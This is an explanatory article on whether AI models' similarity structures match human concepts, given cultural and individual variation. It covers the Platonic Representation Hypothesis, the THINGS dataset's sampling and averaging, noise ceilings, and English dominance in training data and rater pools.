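# Cultural and individual variation in the human concepts that AI models match

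## What it means for a model to converge on human concepts

Artificial intelligence (AI) models learn from text, images or both to treat some things as alike and others as different. Researchers in machine learning and cognitive science compare these patterns of similarity with human judgements, and many report that models organise animals, objects or colours much as people do. But people differ in how they organise these things. Languages divide the colour spectrum at different points and differ in which relatives share a name, and speakers of the same language can disagree about which animals resemble each other. Whether a model's concepts count as "human-like" may therefore depend on which people it is compared with.

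### Concepts and how researchers measure them

Philosophers still dispute what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives the main candidates as mental representations, abilities (such as being able to tell cats from other things and draw conclusions about them) and the abstract meanings of words. Most cognitive scientists treat concepts as mental representations. We can compare people with machines without settling this dispute if we treat a concept as a way of grouping things and relating them to other things, whether in a mind or in a model.

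Very few concepts have definitions, such as "unmarried man" for "bachelor", that survive scrutiny. Philosophers have looked for an agreed definition of knowledge since Edmund Gettier challenged the traditional one in 1963, without finding one. Definitions also leave a good deal of behaviour unexplained. People judge an apple to be a more typical fruit than a plum, and they are quicker to confirm that it is a fruit, although both satisfy any definition of fruit equally well. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on such effects in the 1970s led to prototype theory, which holds that a thing falls under a concept when it has enough of the concept's typical features, none of which is essential.

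Researchers therefore collect judgements instead of definitions. They may ask people to name things, which shows where one word stops applying and another starts. They may ask how alike two things are, or which of three is the odd one out, which also reveals relations that have no name. Or they may ask about features, such as whether a wolf has fur or is dangerous. Researchers can ask a model the same questions or examine its internal activity directly.

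Human concepts involve more than similarity. Most people, including children, say that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. A model could closely match people's similarity judgements and still reason differently about such a case.

### Comparing a human table with a model's

A set's similarity structure is the full pattern of which items in it are more alike than others. Researchers usually compare two such structures with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists developed to compare brains. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first uses of RSA, a comparison of monkeys and humans who had looked at the same pictures of objects. Cells in a monkey's brain have no known counterparts in a human scan, so the researchers tested whether pairs of pictures that produced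 similar activity in the monkeys also did so in the humans. The same method works for an artificial network, whose units have no counterparts in a person either.

*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes how to compare two systems. The researcher chooses the items, builds a table for each system showing how far apart each pair of items is, and then correlates the two tables. A human table can come from ratings. For a model, each item produces a vector, a long list of numbers, and two items count as similar when their vectors point in similar directions, usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Nili and colleagues recommend correlating ranks rather than raw values, because one step on a rating scale may not correspond to a fixed step in a model.

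Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains the idea with the words dog, cat, wolf and jellyfish, which form six pairs. The similarity scores below are invented, and a higher score means the two items are more alike.

| Pair | People's rating (0–10) | People's rank | Model's cosine | Model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 9 | 1 | 0.62 | 2 |
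| dog–wolf | 7 | 2 | 0.71 | 1 |
| cat–wolf | 5 | 3 | 0.48 | 3 |
| cat–jellyfish | 3 | 4 | 0.12 | 5 |
| dog–jellyfish | 2 | 5 | 0.15 | 4 |
| wolf–jellyfish | 1 | 6 | 0.09 | 6 |

With no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between the two ranks of a pair and n is the number of pairs. Four pairs differ by one place, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89.

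Despite the high score, these people put the dog nearest the cat and the model puts it nearest the wolf, and this is the only question in the table on which sensible observers would be likely to differ. The jellyfish raises the score because almost any two systems will agree that it is the outsider. A set of items with a few obvious outsiders will yield a high correlation whatever happens among the rest. Real studies use many more items. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, for example, correlated human similarity judgements with brain responses in this way. But even with more items, a high score can still rest mostly on the easy distinctions.

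### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Convergence is the tendency of different systems to represent the same things as similar to each other. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues made the best-known claim about it, that neural networks with different designs, data and training goals are approaching one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave, who know the world only by its shadows. On this view, pictures and sentences are both shadows of the same events, so a model that gets good enough at either should recover the same pattern behind them.

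To test this, the team gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. For each item, they found its ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many the two models shared. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of a vision model. Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons: fewer internal arrangements work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best arrangement if one exists, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

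They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world, in which a learner is trained to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs that do not. At its optimum, the similarity it assigns to items a and b equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information, log [P(a,b) / P(a)P(b)], which measures how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict. If every picture and every sentence corresponds one-to-one with an event in the world, these frequencies are the same for pictures as for sentences, so a learner trained on pictures and one trained on sentences end up with the same table of similarities.

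The argument depends heavily on the "one-to-one" condition. Huh and colleagues point out that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may never convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse. Differences between languages also make the condition harder to meet. If one language has a single word where another has two, text in the first merges events that text in the second keeps apart. The argument does not guarantee that models which learn from different languages will converge, so this has to be tested by experiment.

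The measured overlap between vision and language models was also modest, reaching at most 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or real difference. Later studies have reached different conclusions about the hypothesis.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, defend a stronger version of the convergence claim for text models. They built a system that learns to translate one model's vectors into another's without seeing any text encoded by both. On passages similar to its training text, it picked the matching vector from 8,192 candidates between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. On medical records, accuracy for one pair fell to 1%.

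Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue for a weaker hypothesis, that models converge on which things are near each other but not on how far apart things are. They showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated, partly because researchers report the best match among many layers and larger models have more layers to try. (Picking the best layer can also inflate RSA scores.) After they corrected for this inflation, a measure that compares whole similarity tables no longer rose clearly with model capability (the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45), but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85.

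In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that vision and language models converge even with each other. When they enlarged the pool of candidate neighbours from 1,024 image-caption pairs to 15 million, the overlap between the two models' nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Both models group cars together but organise them differently. Given a captioned picture of a car and many cars to choose from, a vision model finds another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make.

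In the latest study of this disagreement, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute much of it to the measures used. Matching ten neighbours out of 15 million is a far stricter test than matching ten out of 1,024, and when the number of neighbours grows with the pool, the overlap stays nearly stable. They also found that the correction Gröger and colleagues applied could remove a real trend, so convergence of the whole structure "remains open". As of late 2026, there is good evidence for shared broad groupings but not for a shared fine structure, which is where differences between human populations can easily lie.

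The hypothesis relates models to the world, and it extends to people only if brains share the representation that models are approaching. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) makes this premise explicit and predicts that, if it holds, larger models should match brain activity better. Models might also resemble people for other reasons. Huh and colleagues concede that researchers often try to build systems that imitate human reasoning. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that models share a structure but reject the inference to a fundamental level of reality. They ask whether the structure instead reflects the biological, environmental and cultural conditions under which people produce all the data. If it does, models may resemble each other simply because they resemble the people whose words and pictures they learned from.

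### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A second argument for convergence is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth developed, partly with David Lorell. According to this hypothesis, many kinds of mind in the same environment will find the same concepts useful, because some summaries capture the environment's structure better than others.

*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* retells Wentworth and Lorell's standard example, the temperature of a gas. Nobody can track every particle, but temperature sums up nearly everything that matters about them. Wentworth and Lorell call such a summary a natural latent if it meets two conditions. First, once you know the summary, the parts of the system carry almost no further information about each other. Second, you can work out the summary from different parts of the system, as you can measure a room's temperature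 with a thermometer in any corner. An alien that had never visited Earth might lack our concepts, but it should arrive at some of them after observing the planet for a while.

*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* says, as an everyday impression, that nearly everyone has a concept of a ball and that these concepts pretty much match. That is easy to believe for balls but much less obvious for colours, relatives or moral wrongs, where the environment may allow several good summaries and a community settles on one. The explainer also notes that large language models have mostly observed human writing and human feedback, not the physical world. Even if the hypothesis is right, the regularities such a model finds will include the writers' habits.

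### Which humans

Most of these comparisons represent human concepts with a single table of ratings averaged over one sample, which can hide differences between groups. Suppose that the ratings of the four animals above came from people who think of dogs and cats together as pets, and that an equal number of other people think of dogs and wolves together as canines. The second group gives dog–wolf a 9 and dog–cat a 7, and agrees with the first on everything else. Both pairs then average 8, although nobody in either group rates them equally. The model's correlation is 0.89 with the pet group, 0.94 with the canine group and 0.93 with the average. A reader who sees only 0.93 cannot tell that there are two groups or that the model matches one better than the other.

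Averaging is well justified when people differ only by measurement error. Nili and colleagues simulated twelve subjects who shared one true pattern plus random noise, and the averaged table recovered that pattern better than the single-subject tables did. But they built the shared pattern into the simulation, and applying the result to real people means assuming that they share one too.

The choice of sample adds a different problem, because an average leaves out anyone who was not sampled. In their 2010 article *The weirdest people in the world?*, Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan coined the acronym WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) for the societies that supply most of psychology's research subjects. They argued that these subjects are often unusual by world standards in areas that include visual perception, reasoning about categories and moral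 judgement, so findings about them may not hold for humans in general. The label describes populations and does not imply that everyone in a WEIRD country thinks alike.

Variation between cultures has limits. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a study of musical rhythm with 39 groups of participants in 15 countries. Everywhere, people tended to hear rhythms as simple whole-number ratios, but which ratios stood out depended heavily on the local music. The groups shared this bias but differed in their conceptual schemes, meaning how each population divides up a domain.

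People can differ in their words, in how they group things and in their attitudes, and studies of AI often fail to distinguish these differences. Speakers of a language with one word for both dogs and wolves lack a verbal distinction that English speakers have, though they may still tell the animals apart and treat them differently. People who class dogs as pets and people who class them with wolves as canines can have the same words but group the animals differently. Two people who agree on how wolves relate to dogs may still differ in attitude, for example over whether farmers should be free to shoot wolves. Muttenthaler and colleagues similarly note that resolving a disagreement requires attention both to people's opinions and to how they represent the matter.

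Evidence that a model matches a group of people in one respect does not show that it matches them in others. A model that answers opinion surveys much as Americans do may not group animals as they do. A model that handles every kinship term in a language correctly may still judge how similar relatives are in a way that follows the pattern of another language.

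## Who supplies the human reference data

Researchers score a model's concepts against human judgements, called human reference data. For everyday objects, many researchers use one collection, THINGS, which a team at the US National Institute of Mental Health built from pictures of 1,854 objects and millions of judgements about how alike they are. The meaning of a good score on THINGS depends on how the team chose the objects, who judged them and how the researchers combined the answers.

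### Choosing the objects

Hebart, Dickter and colleagues chose the objects in their picture database, THINGS, from American English vocabulary. They started with a list of about 40,000 words rated for concreteness and kept the 8,671 nouns that scored at least 4 out of 5. They then removed by hand words for things that are hard to photograph or to recognise without a label. They also removed relatives ("granddaughter"), people in particular roles ("doctor"), places one can walk around in ("garden") and a few words they judged very unusual ("wishbone"). Researchers therefore cannot use THINGS to test kinship concepts, which differ a great deal between languages.

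After merging synonyms and splitting words with two meanings, such as "bat", the team had 3,228 candidate objects. They showed a photograph of each to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Ten workers typed a name for each picture, and the team dropped 1,374 objects, mostly because too few workers gave the expected name. In 706 of these cases, workers had used a broader word, such as "bird" for a blue jay.

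This is a sensible way to get recognisable pictures, but it kept only the 1,854 objects that these workers could name in English. An object that is ordinary in Lagos or Hanoi but has no common American name could not get onto the list. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* acknowledges that the American English source may bias results.

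### The workers and their task

In the similarity task, workers saw three photographs without labels and clicked on the one least like the other two. The instructions did not say what "alike" meant. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) point out in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* that someone shown a tomato, a lipstick and a rock might pair the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because people can throw both. The answer depends on what a person notices, so the data depend on who the workers are.

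These workers also came from Mechanical Turk, and they earned ten cents for 20 choices, about a minute's work. According to *THINGS-data*, 14,025 people made 5.5 million choices. The team excluded workers who answered too fast, repeated the same response too often or gave more than three different ages. That left 12,340 people and 4.70 million choices, an average of about 380 per person. Workers could do as many sets of 20 as they liked, so those who did more sets have more influence on the data.

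Of the workers who remained, 6,619 said they were women and 4,400 said they were men. The average reported age was about 37, but 42% gave no age. Workers could also report their ethnicity, but the paper doesn't break down the answers. It also doesn't give the workers' country, first language or education, so readers can only guess from the website the workers used whether most were Americans or graduates.

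Researchers who reuse the data have also had to guess about the workers. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, describe them as "tech-savvy English-speakers" and concede that this may limit how far the results generalise. They argue that the problem is small because relative similarity judgements are robust across demographic groups, citing an earlier study of the first 1.46 million THINGS choices. But *THINGS-data*, which came out three years after that study and shares several of its authors, still lists differences by gender and age as an open question. Du and colleagues also describe the workers as right-handed, but that detail seems to come from the description of the seven volunteers whose brains the THINGS team scanned.

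### How choices become dimensions

The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, and the workers judged fewer than half a percent of them. To estimate the rest, Zheng and colleagues developed a method called Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding (SPoSE). It gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative, and each number stands for how strongly the object has some property. To find the similarity S of two objects, the method multiplies their numbers property by property and adds up the results. The probability that a worker treats i and j as the matching pair among i, j and k is then

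P(i,j) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)].

Suppose only two properties matter, being an animal and belonging in a pasture. Let a cow have the values (1, 1), a chicken (2, 0) and grass (0, 1). The similarities are 2 for cow and chicken, 1 for cow and grass, and 0 for chicken and grass. The formula predicts that workers will pair the cow with the chicken 67% of the time, the cow with the grass 24% and the chicken with the grass 9%.

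In the real method, nobody chooses the properties in advance. The computer starts with random numbers on 90 or 100 dimensions and adjusts them to make the workers' choices as probable as possible. A penalty on large numbers pushes most values towards zero, and the researchers discard dimensions whose values are all close to zero. They then look at which objects score highest on each remaining dimension and name it, for example "food-related", "animal-related" or "red". The first 1.45 million choices yielded 49 dimensions, and the full set yielded 66.

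The 67% in the example could come about in two ways. Every worker might choose cow and chicken two times out of three, or two-thirds of the workers might always choose that pair while the others never do. SPoSE fits the same numbers in both cases. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that, because they pooled choices from many people, they did not separate one person's inconsistency from differences between people.

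When the 49 dimensions were published, the neuroscientist Maximilian Riesenhuber took them as evidence that people share a mental representation of objects. *How the mind sees the world* (Riesenhuber, 2020) gives some support for this view: dimensions estimated from one group of participants predicted the similarity judgements of new participants almost as well as the data allowed. But both groups came from the same kind of online pool, so the test could not show whether that pool differs from everyone else. Riesenhuber also suggested trying the task, which needs no words, on populations that might have different concepts.

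### What an average hides

Some people pair a cow with a chicken because both are animals, and others pair it with grass because cows eat grass. In a hypothetical example, one group rates the similarity of cow and chicken at 0.9 and of cow and grass at 0.3. A second group reverses those two ratings, and both groups rate chicken and grass at 0.1.

| Pair | First group | Second group | Average, 50/50 sample | Average, 80/20 sample |
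|---|---|---|---|---|
| cow–chicken | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| cow–grass | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| chicken–grass | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

As in the earlier example of dogs and wolves, the average of a 50/50 sample describes neither group. A model that gave the average ratings would get a perfect score, while a model that exactly reproduced either group's ratings would reach only 0.87 on Spearman's rank correlation.

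With an 80/20 sample, the average judgements resemble the first group's but are slightly less extreme. A model that copies the first group now gets a rank correlation of 1, and a model that copies the second gets 0.5. Each model reproduces its group's judgements without error. Their scores differ only because the researchers recruited four times as many people from the first group, and readers can't tell from the final table that the second group exists.

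Averages remain useful for predicting what a typical member of the sample will do, but it is a mistake to treat an average as the concept that everyone in the sample holds.

### The noise ceiling

Human answers vary, so no model can predict all of them. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the best score any model could get on the data, and report how close a model comes to it. For the odd-one-out task, Zheng and colleagues collected many answers to the same triplets. A model scores best by always giving the majority answer, so they defined the ceiling as the average share of workers who chose that answer. The ceiling was 67.3% on 614 triplets with at least 20 answers each. SPoSE predicted 63.7% of the choices, about 95% of the ceiling.

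This calculation treats all disagreement as noise, whatever its source. If 80% of workers always put the cow with the chicken and 20% always put it with the grass, the ceiling for that triplet is 80%. A model that always gives the majority's answer scores 80%, or 100% of the ceiling, although it mispredicts the same 20% of workers every time. A model that always gives the minority's answer scores 20%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

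Researchers can separate wavering from disagreement by asking each person the same question twice. If all workers wavered alike, with an 80% chance of choosing the chicken and a 20% chance of choosing the grass, a worker's two answers would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If the workers belonged to two groups with fixed opinions, each worker's two answers would always agree.

*THINGS-data* reports such a test. The ceiling was about 68% when different people judged the same triplets and about 86% when the same people judged a triplet twice. Wavering between answers alone cannot easily explain this gap. If everyone drew answers at random from the same set of probabilities, two answers to a triplet would agree, on average, no more often than people chose the most popular answer, which was about 68% of the time.

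Memory probably explains part of the gap, because participants saw the repeat only 16 to 20 triplets after the original, often within about a minute. The THINGS team therefore treats 86% as an upper limit. They still conclude that models of individual participants might capture a good deal of variation that the pooled model misses. The test cannot show whether that variation follows culture, expertise or personal habit, and people within one population can differ in expertise and habit but not in culture.

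The correction that Du and colleagues applied to their similarity scores has a similar problem. They divided the correlation between model and human tables by a measure of reliability, which they got by splitting each system's answers into two halves and correlating the halves. But if a large sample contains two groups, random halves will contain roughly the same mixture and produce similar averages. High reliability therefore shows that the average is stable, but the people in the sample may still disagree.

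### Comparing THINGS workers with two AI models

Du and colleagues carried out one of the largest comparisons of human and model concepts. Most of the team worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, but they took all their human similarity judgements from the 4.7 million choices of the THINGS workers. They gave the same triplets to ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which are now several generations old. Gemini received the pictures, while ChatGPT-3.5, which could not process images, received the name and a short description of each object. The team then used SPoSE to extract 66 dimensions from each model's choices and compared them with the 66 from the human choices.

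Of the 66 dimensions, 38 had a counterpart in all three systems under a lenient threshold, a correlation above 0.2. With a threshold of 0.4, 31 of ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's corresponded to human ones. Dimensions for animals, food and technology appeared in all three systems. The workers also relied on colour and shape, with separate dimensions for red, white and black that neither model had. The models had some finer category dimensions, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock.

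A simple classifier used an object's position on the 66 dimensions to pick its category from 18 options, such as vehicle, tool or clothing. It was right 87% of the time with the human dimensions, 83% with ChatGPT-3.5's and 78% with Gemini's, compared with about 10% for guessing. This is good evidence that the models had learned the same broad groupings as the workers.

In the study, the 66 dimensions reached 87% of the noise ceiling for ChatGPT-3.5, 86% for Gemini and 95% for humans. These figures measure how well each system's dimensions predict its own choices, not how well the models agree with people. The team estimated each model's ceiling by asking that model the same question 14 to 25 times, whereas the human ceiling comes from many people, so it includes their disagreements as well as their lapses.

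Whether 38 shared dimensions is a lot also depends on how many the THINGS workers share with other people, such as farmers in rural China. If the two groups shared 40, the models would be about as close to the THINGS workers as the farmers are, but if they shared 60, the models would be rather less similar to the workers than the farmers are. Du and colleagues had only one human sample, so they could not make this comparison.

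### From yardstick to training material

Other researchers treat the workers' choices as correct answers. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) scores models by the share of THINGS choices they predict and uses the human responses as "ground truth labels". This measure counts it as an error when a model groups objects the way a minority of the workers did.

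THINGS has also been used to train models. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) trained a "teacher" model to imitate the workers' choices. They used it to label a much larger number of new triplets, then retrained several vision models on those labels. They tested the retrained models on Levels, a new set of human odd-one-out choices they collected. On triplets from broadly different categories, the models matched the majority answer 66% to 69% of the time, while agreement among the human participants was 62%.

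Muttenthaler and colleagues explain that each correct answer in Levels is the majority's choice, so a model trained on pooled judgements can agree with the majority more often than most individuals do without being more human than they are. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no such training, did about as well as the better ordinary vision models and clearly worse than the retrained ones.

The same study contains some of the better evidence that pooled judgements capture something widely shared. Where a retrained model and an ordinary one disagreed, every participant sided more often with the retrained one. The participants were recruited through Prolific, whereas the judgements in THINGS came from Mechanical Turk workers. If THINGS reflected only those workers' habits, at least some of the participants should not have favoured the retrained model. It is unclear how else the two groups differed. The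 *Human Evaluation (HumanEval) Codebook* (Born, 2024) shows that the study's demographic questions covered only gender and age.

### Other reference sets

Some studies are more specific about their participants. *Words are all you need* (2022), which tests how well language can stand in for human similarity judgements, used 1,492 participants from Mechanical Turk. They had to live in the United States and to have completed more than 5,000 earlier tasks with a 99% approval rate. This made them very experienced online workers, unlike most Americans.

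Other datasets are much smaller. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* compares neural networks with the judgements of 16 volunteers, 12 of them women, whose average age was 28. An ethics committee at Maastricht University in the Netherlands approved the experiment. The researchers averaged the volunteers' judgements of 92 pictures into one table and used it as the human standard.

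Some reference data are ratings of words rather than judgments of similarity between pictures. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared language models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. One of their sources, the Glasgow Norms, contains ratings from 829 people. Norms like these give each word a typical rating on each scale, which, like an averaged similarity table, doesn't show how individuals differ.

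Quality control can narrow a sample further. *Context Matters* (2019), a study of how well word statistics recover human judgements, recruited 139 Mechanical Turk workers to rate similarities among animals and among vehicles, and kept 93 of them. Many of those excluded had given the same answer to every question, which is a good reason to drop someone. But in a related task, where workers rated objects' features, the researchers also excluded 124 people whose answers correlated poorly with the average response. That rule removes people who click at random, but it would also remove a careful person who sees animals differently from most of the sample, and the remaining data would then show more agreement than there was among the recruits.

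### Evidence from other languages and countries

Psychologists can collect data on word meaning from a much wider range of people. In *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages*, Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 25,163 participants in 19 languages. In semantic priming, people respond faster to a word such as "nurse" just after a related word such as "doctor" than after an unrelated one. The researchers found priming across the languages as a whole. A statistical model that allowed for differences between languages fitted the results better than one that did not, so the size of the effect varied.

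This is strong evidence that links between related words are not peculiar to English speakers, but weaker evidence that populations share a similarity structure. A priming experiment shows that people respond faster to a related pair than to an unrelated one. It does not measure whether they consider a cow closer to a chicken or to grass, so two populations could show equally strong priming but order such pairs differently. Cross-cultural experiments with triads like cow, chicken and grass have found such differences.

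A more direct test would give the THINGS triplets to people in several countries. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published one. The closest is a small experiment in *Object Space is Embodied* (2024), whose participants filled in a handedness questionnaire in Chinese. They made 6,272 odd-one-out choices among everyday objects, an average of 523 each, which implies about a dozen participants. The matrix covered only 22 objects and the experiment did not repeat THINGS, so we cannot tell from it whether Chinese and American participants would arrive at the same dimensions.

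A proper repeat would be fairly easy to run, because the task uses pictures and only its instructions need translating. Choosing the objects would be harder. Keeping the original 1,854 would let researchers compare the answers directly, but people in every country would be sorting a list drawn from American English. Researchers would also need to include some objects that local people consider ordinary, and to record the participants' country, languages and education, which the original THINGS paper does not report.

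## How training text and feedback favour some populations

Researchers compare a model's concepts with people's judgments of how alike objects are, but the model gets those concepts mainly from other people, who wrote its training text or later rated its answers. Atari, Xue and colleagues explain in *Which Humans?* that these writers and raters are unlikely to be a fair sample of humanity, because people outside WEIRD societies are less likely to be literate, to use the internet, or to have writing that AI companies can easily collect.

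### Who is online and what crawlers collect

ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, while 2 billion do not. The share is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones, and 82% in cities and 63% in the countryside. People who keep cattle live mostly in the countryside, so those who know most about cows and grass are probably less likely than others to write about them online. Internet users who only watch videos and send private messages also leave almost no public text that could enter a training set.

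Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to Common Crawl, Google, Meta and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online, have built training sets from it. Estimates of how much online text is in English vary because they count different things. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) covers pages in Common Crawl and datasets on Hugging Face. *Infini-News* (2026) covers 1.36 billion articles from Common Crawl's news archive, and W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* counts whole websites.

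| What they counted | Share in English | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in Common Crawl | 42% | Wilson and colleagues |
| Text datasets on Hugging Face, by size | 57% | Wilson and colleagues |
| News articles, 2016–2026 | 37% | *Infini-News* |
| Websites, August 2026 | 49.5% | W3Techs |
| For comparison: the world's speakers | 18% | Wilson and colleagues |

None of these figures is exact. OBDILCI's *MAIN PROJECT-ENGLISH@WEB*, from an observatory of languages on the internet, calls W3Techs a biased source on languages, though a reliable one on web technology. Common Crawl (2024) bases its statistics on a program that guesses the main language of each page and recognises only 160 languages. Still, in every count, English's share of web content is at least twice its share of speakers. These counts don't show how much of this English comes from WEIRD societies, since Indians and Nigerians write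 in English too.

Some of the imbalance can arise when the text is collected. Common Crawl has at times set its crawler to ask websites for English content, so a site that offers the same page in several languages may return the English version. It now also asks volunteers for the addresses of pages in other languages. Vaughan (2025) reports that 67 people had helped add over 4,700 addresses, a tiny number for an archive of the web.

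### What filters keep and what developers disclose

Developers use only part of the text that crawlers collect. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company selected text for a South Korean model, built under a government programme and meant to understand the Korean language and culture deeply. The company had about 16.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of candidate text, far more than it could use. A small model scored each document from 0 to 4 for educational value, and the company set a minimum score for each subject area.

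SK Telecom's two main web collections held 9.1 trillion tokens of English and 1.37 trillion of Korean, making the text 87% English. In the first stage of training, the company used 40% of the English and 82% of the Korean, which lowered the English share to 77%. These figures leave out code, books and text written by other models. A developer can therefore shift the balance towards its own language, but SK Telecom used most of its Korean web text and still trained on over three times as much English.

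Filters also select for style. Common Crawl describes a test in which rewriting documents in the style of Wikipedia reversed the decision of a widely used filter for educational text on about 7% of them. Such a filter could select an encyclopedia entry that classes the cow as a mammal over a herder's post about grazing, and so favour one way of grouping things even among texts in the same language.

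Few developers disclose how their final training mixture divides by language. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 releases of openly available models and found only two that met their criterion for disclosing this breakdown. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, met the criterion, but the later Llama 3.1 did not. Even the 14 most open releases failed it, although outsiders could in principle count the languages in their data. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, cite English shares of about 93% for GPT-3 and 90% for Llama 2, but both models are too old to be a good guide to current ones.

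### Who gives feedback

A model first learns from large amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, people write example answers or choose between the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they wrote or chose. Some of these judgements now come from other models. Atari and colleagues point out that societies differ in what they consider harmful or offensive, so which remarks a model treats as offensive may depend on who rated its answers.

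Developers disclose little about these raters. The audit by Islam and Zaman covers only pretraining, and Wilson and colleagues write that the labour behind AI data is seldom reported. Some of the evidence therefore comes from the workers. Wilson and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya. Most were aged 20 to 40, 120 had labelled data, and 33 had verified user preferences. Fifty-one said they had worked directly for OpenAI and 35 for Meta. The most common pay was 200 to 300 US dollars a month, compared with a national average of 540.

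The respondents volunteered through a workers' collective, so the survey can't show what share of all raters are Kenyan, and it doesn't link anyone's judgements to a particular model. It does show that WEIRD populations don't supply all the human labour. It is less clear whether Kenyan raters make a model's concepts more Kenyan, because raters who have to follow a company's guidelines may pass on the company's idea of a good answer instead of their own.

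### The mixture account

A simple calculation shows how unequal shares of text could affect a model's associations. Suppose that group g writes a share λ_g of the training text, and let p_g(w|c) be the probability that word w follows context c in that group's writing. A model that learns to predict the next word, and has no clue who is writing, does best if it gives w the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by their shares:

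p(w|c) = Σ λ_g p_g(w|c).

Suppose one group writes 90% of the training text and follows "cow" with "grass" 20% of the time, while another writes the remaining 10% and follows "cow" with "grass" 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 uses of "cow", "grass" follows 180 of the first group's 900 and 60 of the second group's 100. The model's default probability of "grass" after "cow" is therefore 240 in 1,000, or 24%, which is close to the majority's 20% and far from the minority's 60%.

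Strictly, λ should be each group's share of the sentences about cows, so a minority can have more influence on the topics it writes about most. If people in the second group mention cows twice as often as people in the first, their share of these sentences is 18% and the default rises to 0.27.

If the model always gives its most likely answer, the minority's association can disappear. Suppose the first group follows "cow" with "milk" 50% of the time and the second group does so 20% of the time. The model then gives "milk" a probability of 0.47, higher than any other answer, so it never answers "grass". Post-training may narrow the range of answers further.

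A prompt usually contains some evidence about who is writing. If its language raises the weight of the second group from 0.1 to 0.9, the probability of "grass" becomes 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.56. By Bayes' rule, a cue multiplies the odds that the writer belongs to the second group by how many times more common the cue is in that group's text than in the first group's. The odds start at 1 to 9, so the cue must be 81 times more common to bring them to 9 to 1. A language that hardly anyone outside the second group uses would easily meet this condition. A local expression in an English sentence might be only nine times more common, which would raise the weight to 0.5 and the probability of "grass" to 0.40.

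The account predicts that a model will follow the majority by default and that a suitable cue will recover part of the minority's pattern. Both predictions should apply to similarity as well as to single words, because a language model learns which things are alike largely from the words that occur around their names.

### A test with American and British English

Nayeem and Rafiei provide evidence on both predictions from American and British English, which are fairly easy to tell apart in writing. They measured whether a text leans American or British by looking up its short phrases in collections of American and British books. This method correctly identified 93% of news passages of known origin.

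In six collections of pretraining text, between 72% and 80% of the text leaned towards American English. In 21 public post-training datasets, 28.9 million words had distinct American and British forms, such as different spellings, and 76% of them were in the American form. The share was above 80% in the data on preferences and safety.

Ten models were then asked to answer questions in "English", with any question containing a telltale word removed. Between 66% and 79% of the answers leaned American, depending on the model and the type of question. This is close to the American share of the pretraining text, as the mixture account predicts, although classifying whole answers is not quite the same as measuring a word's probability.

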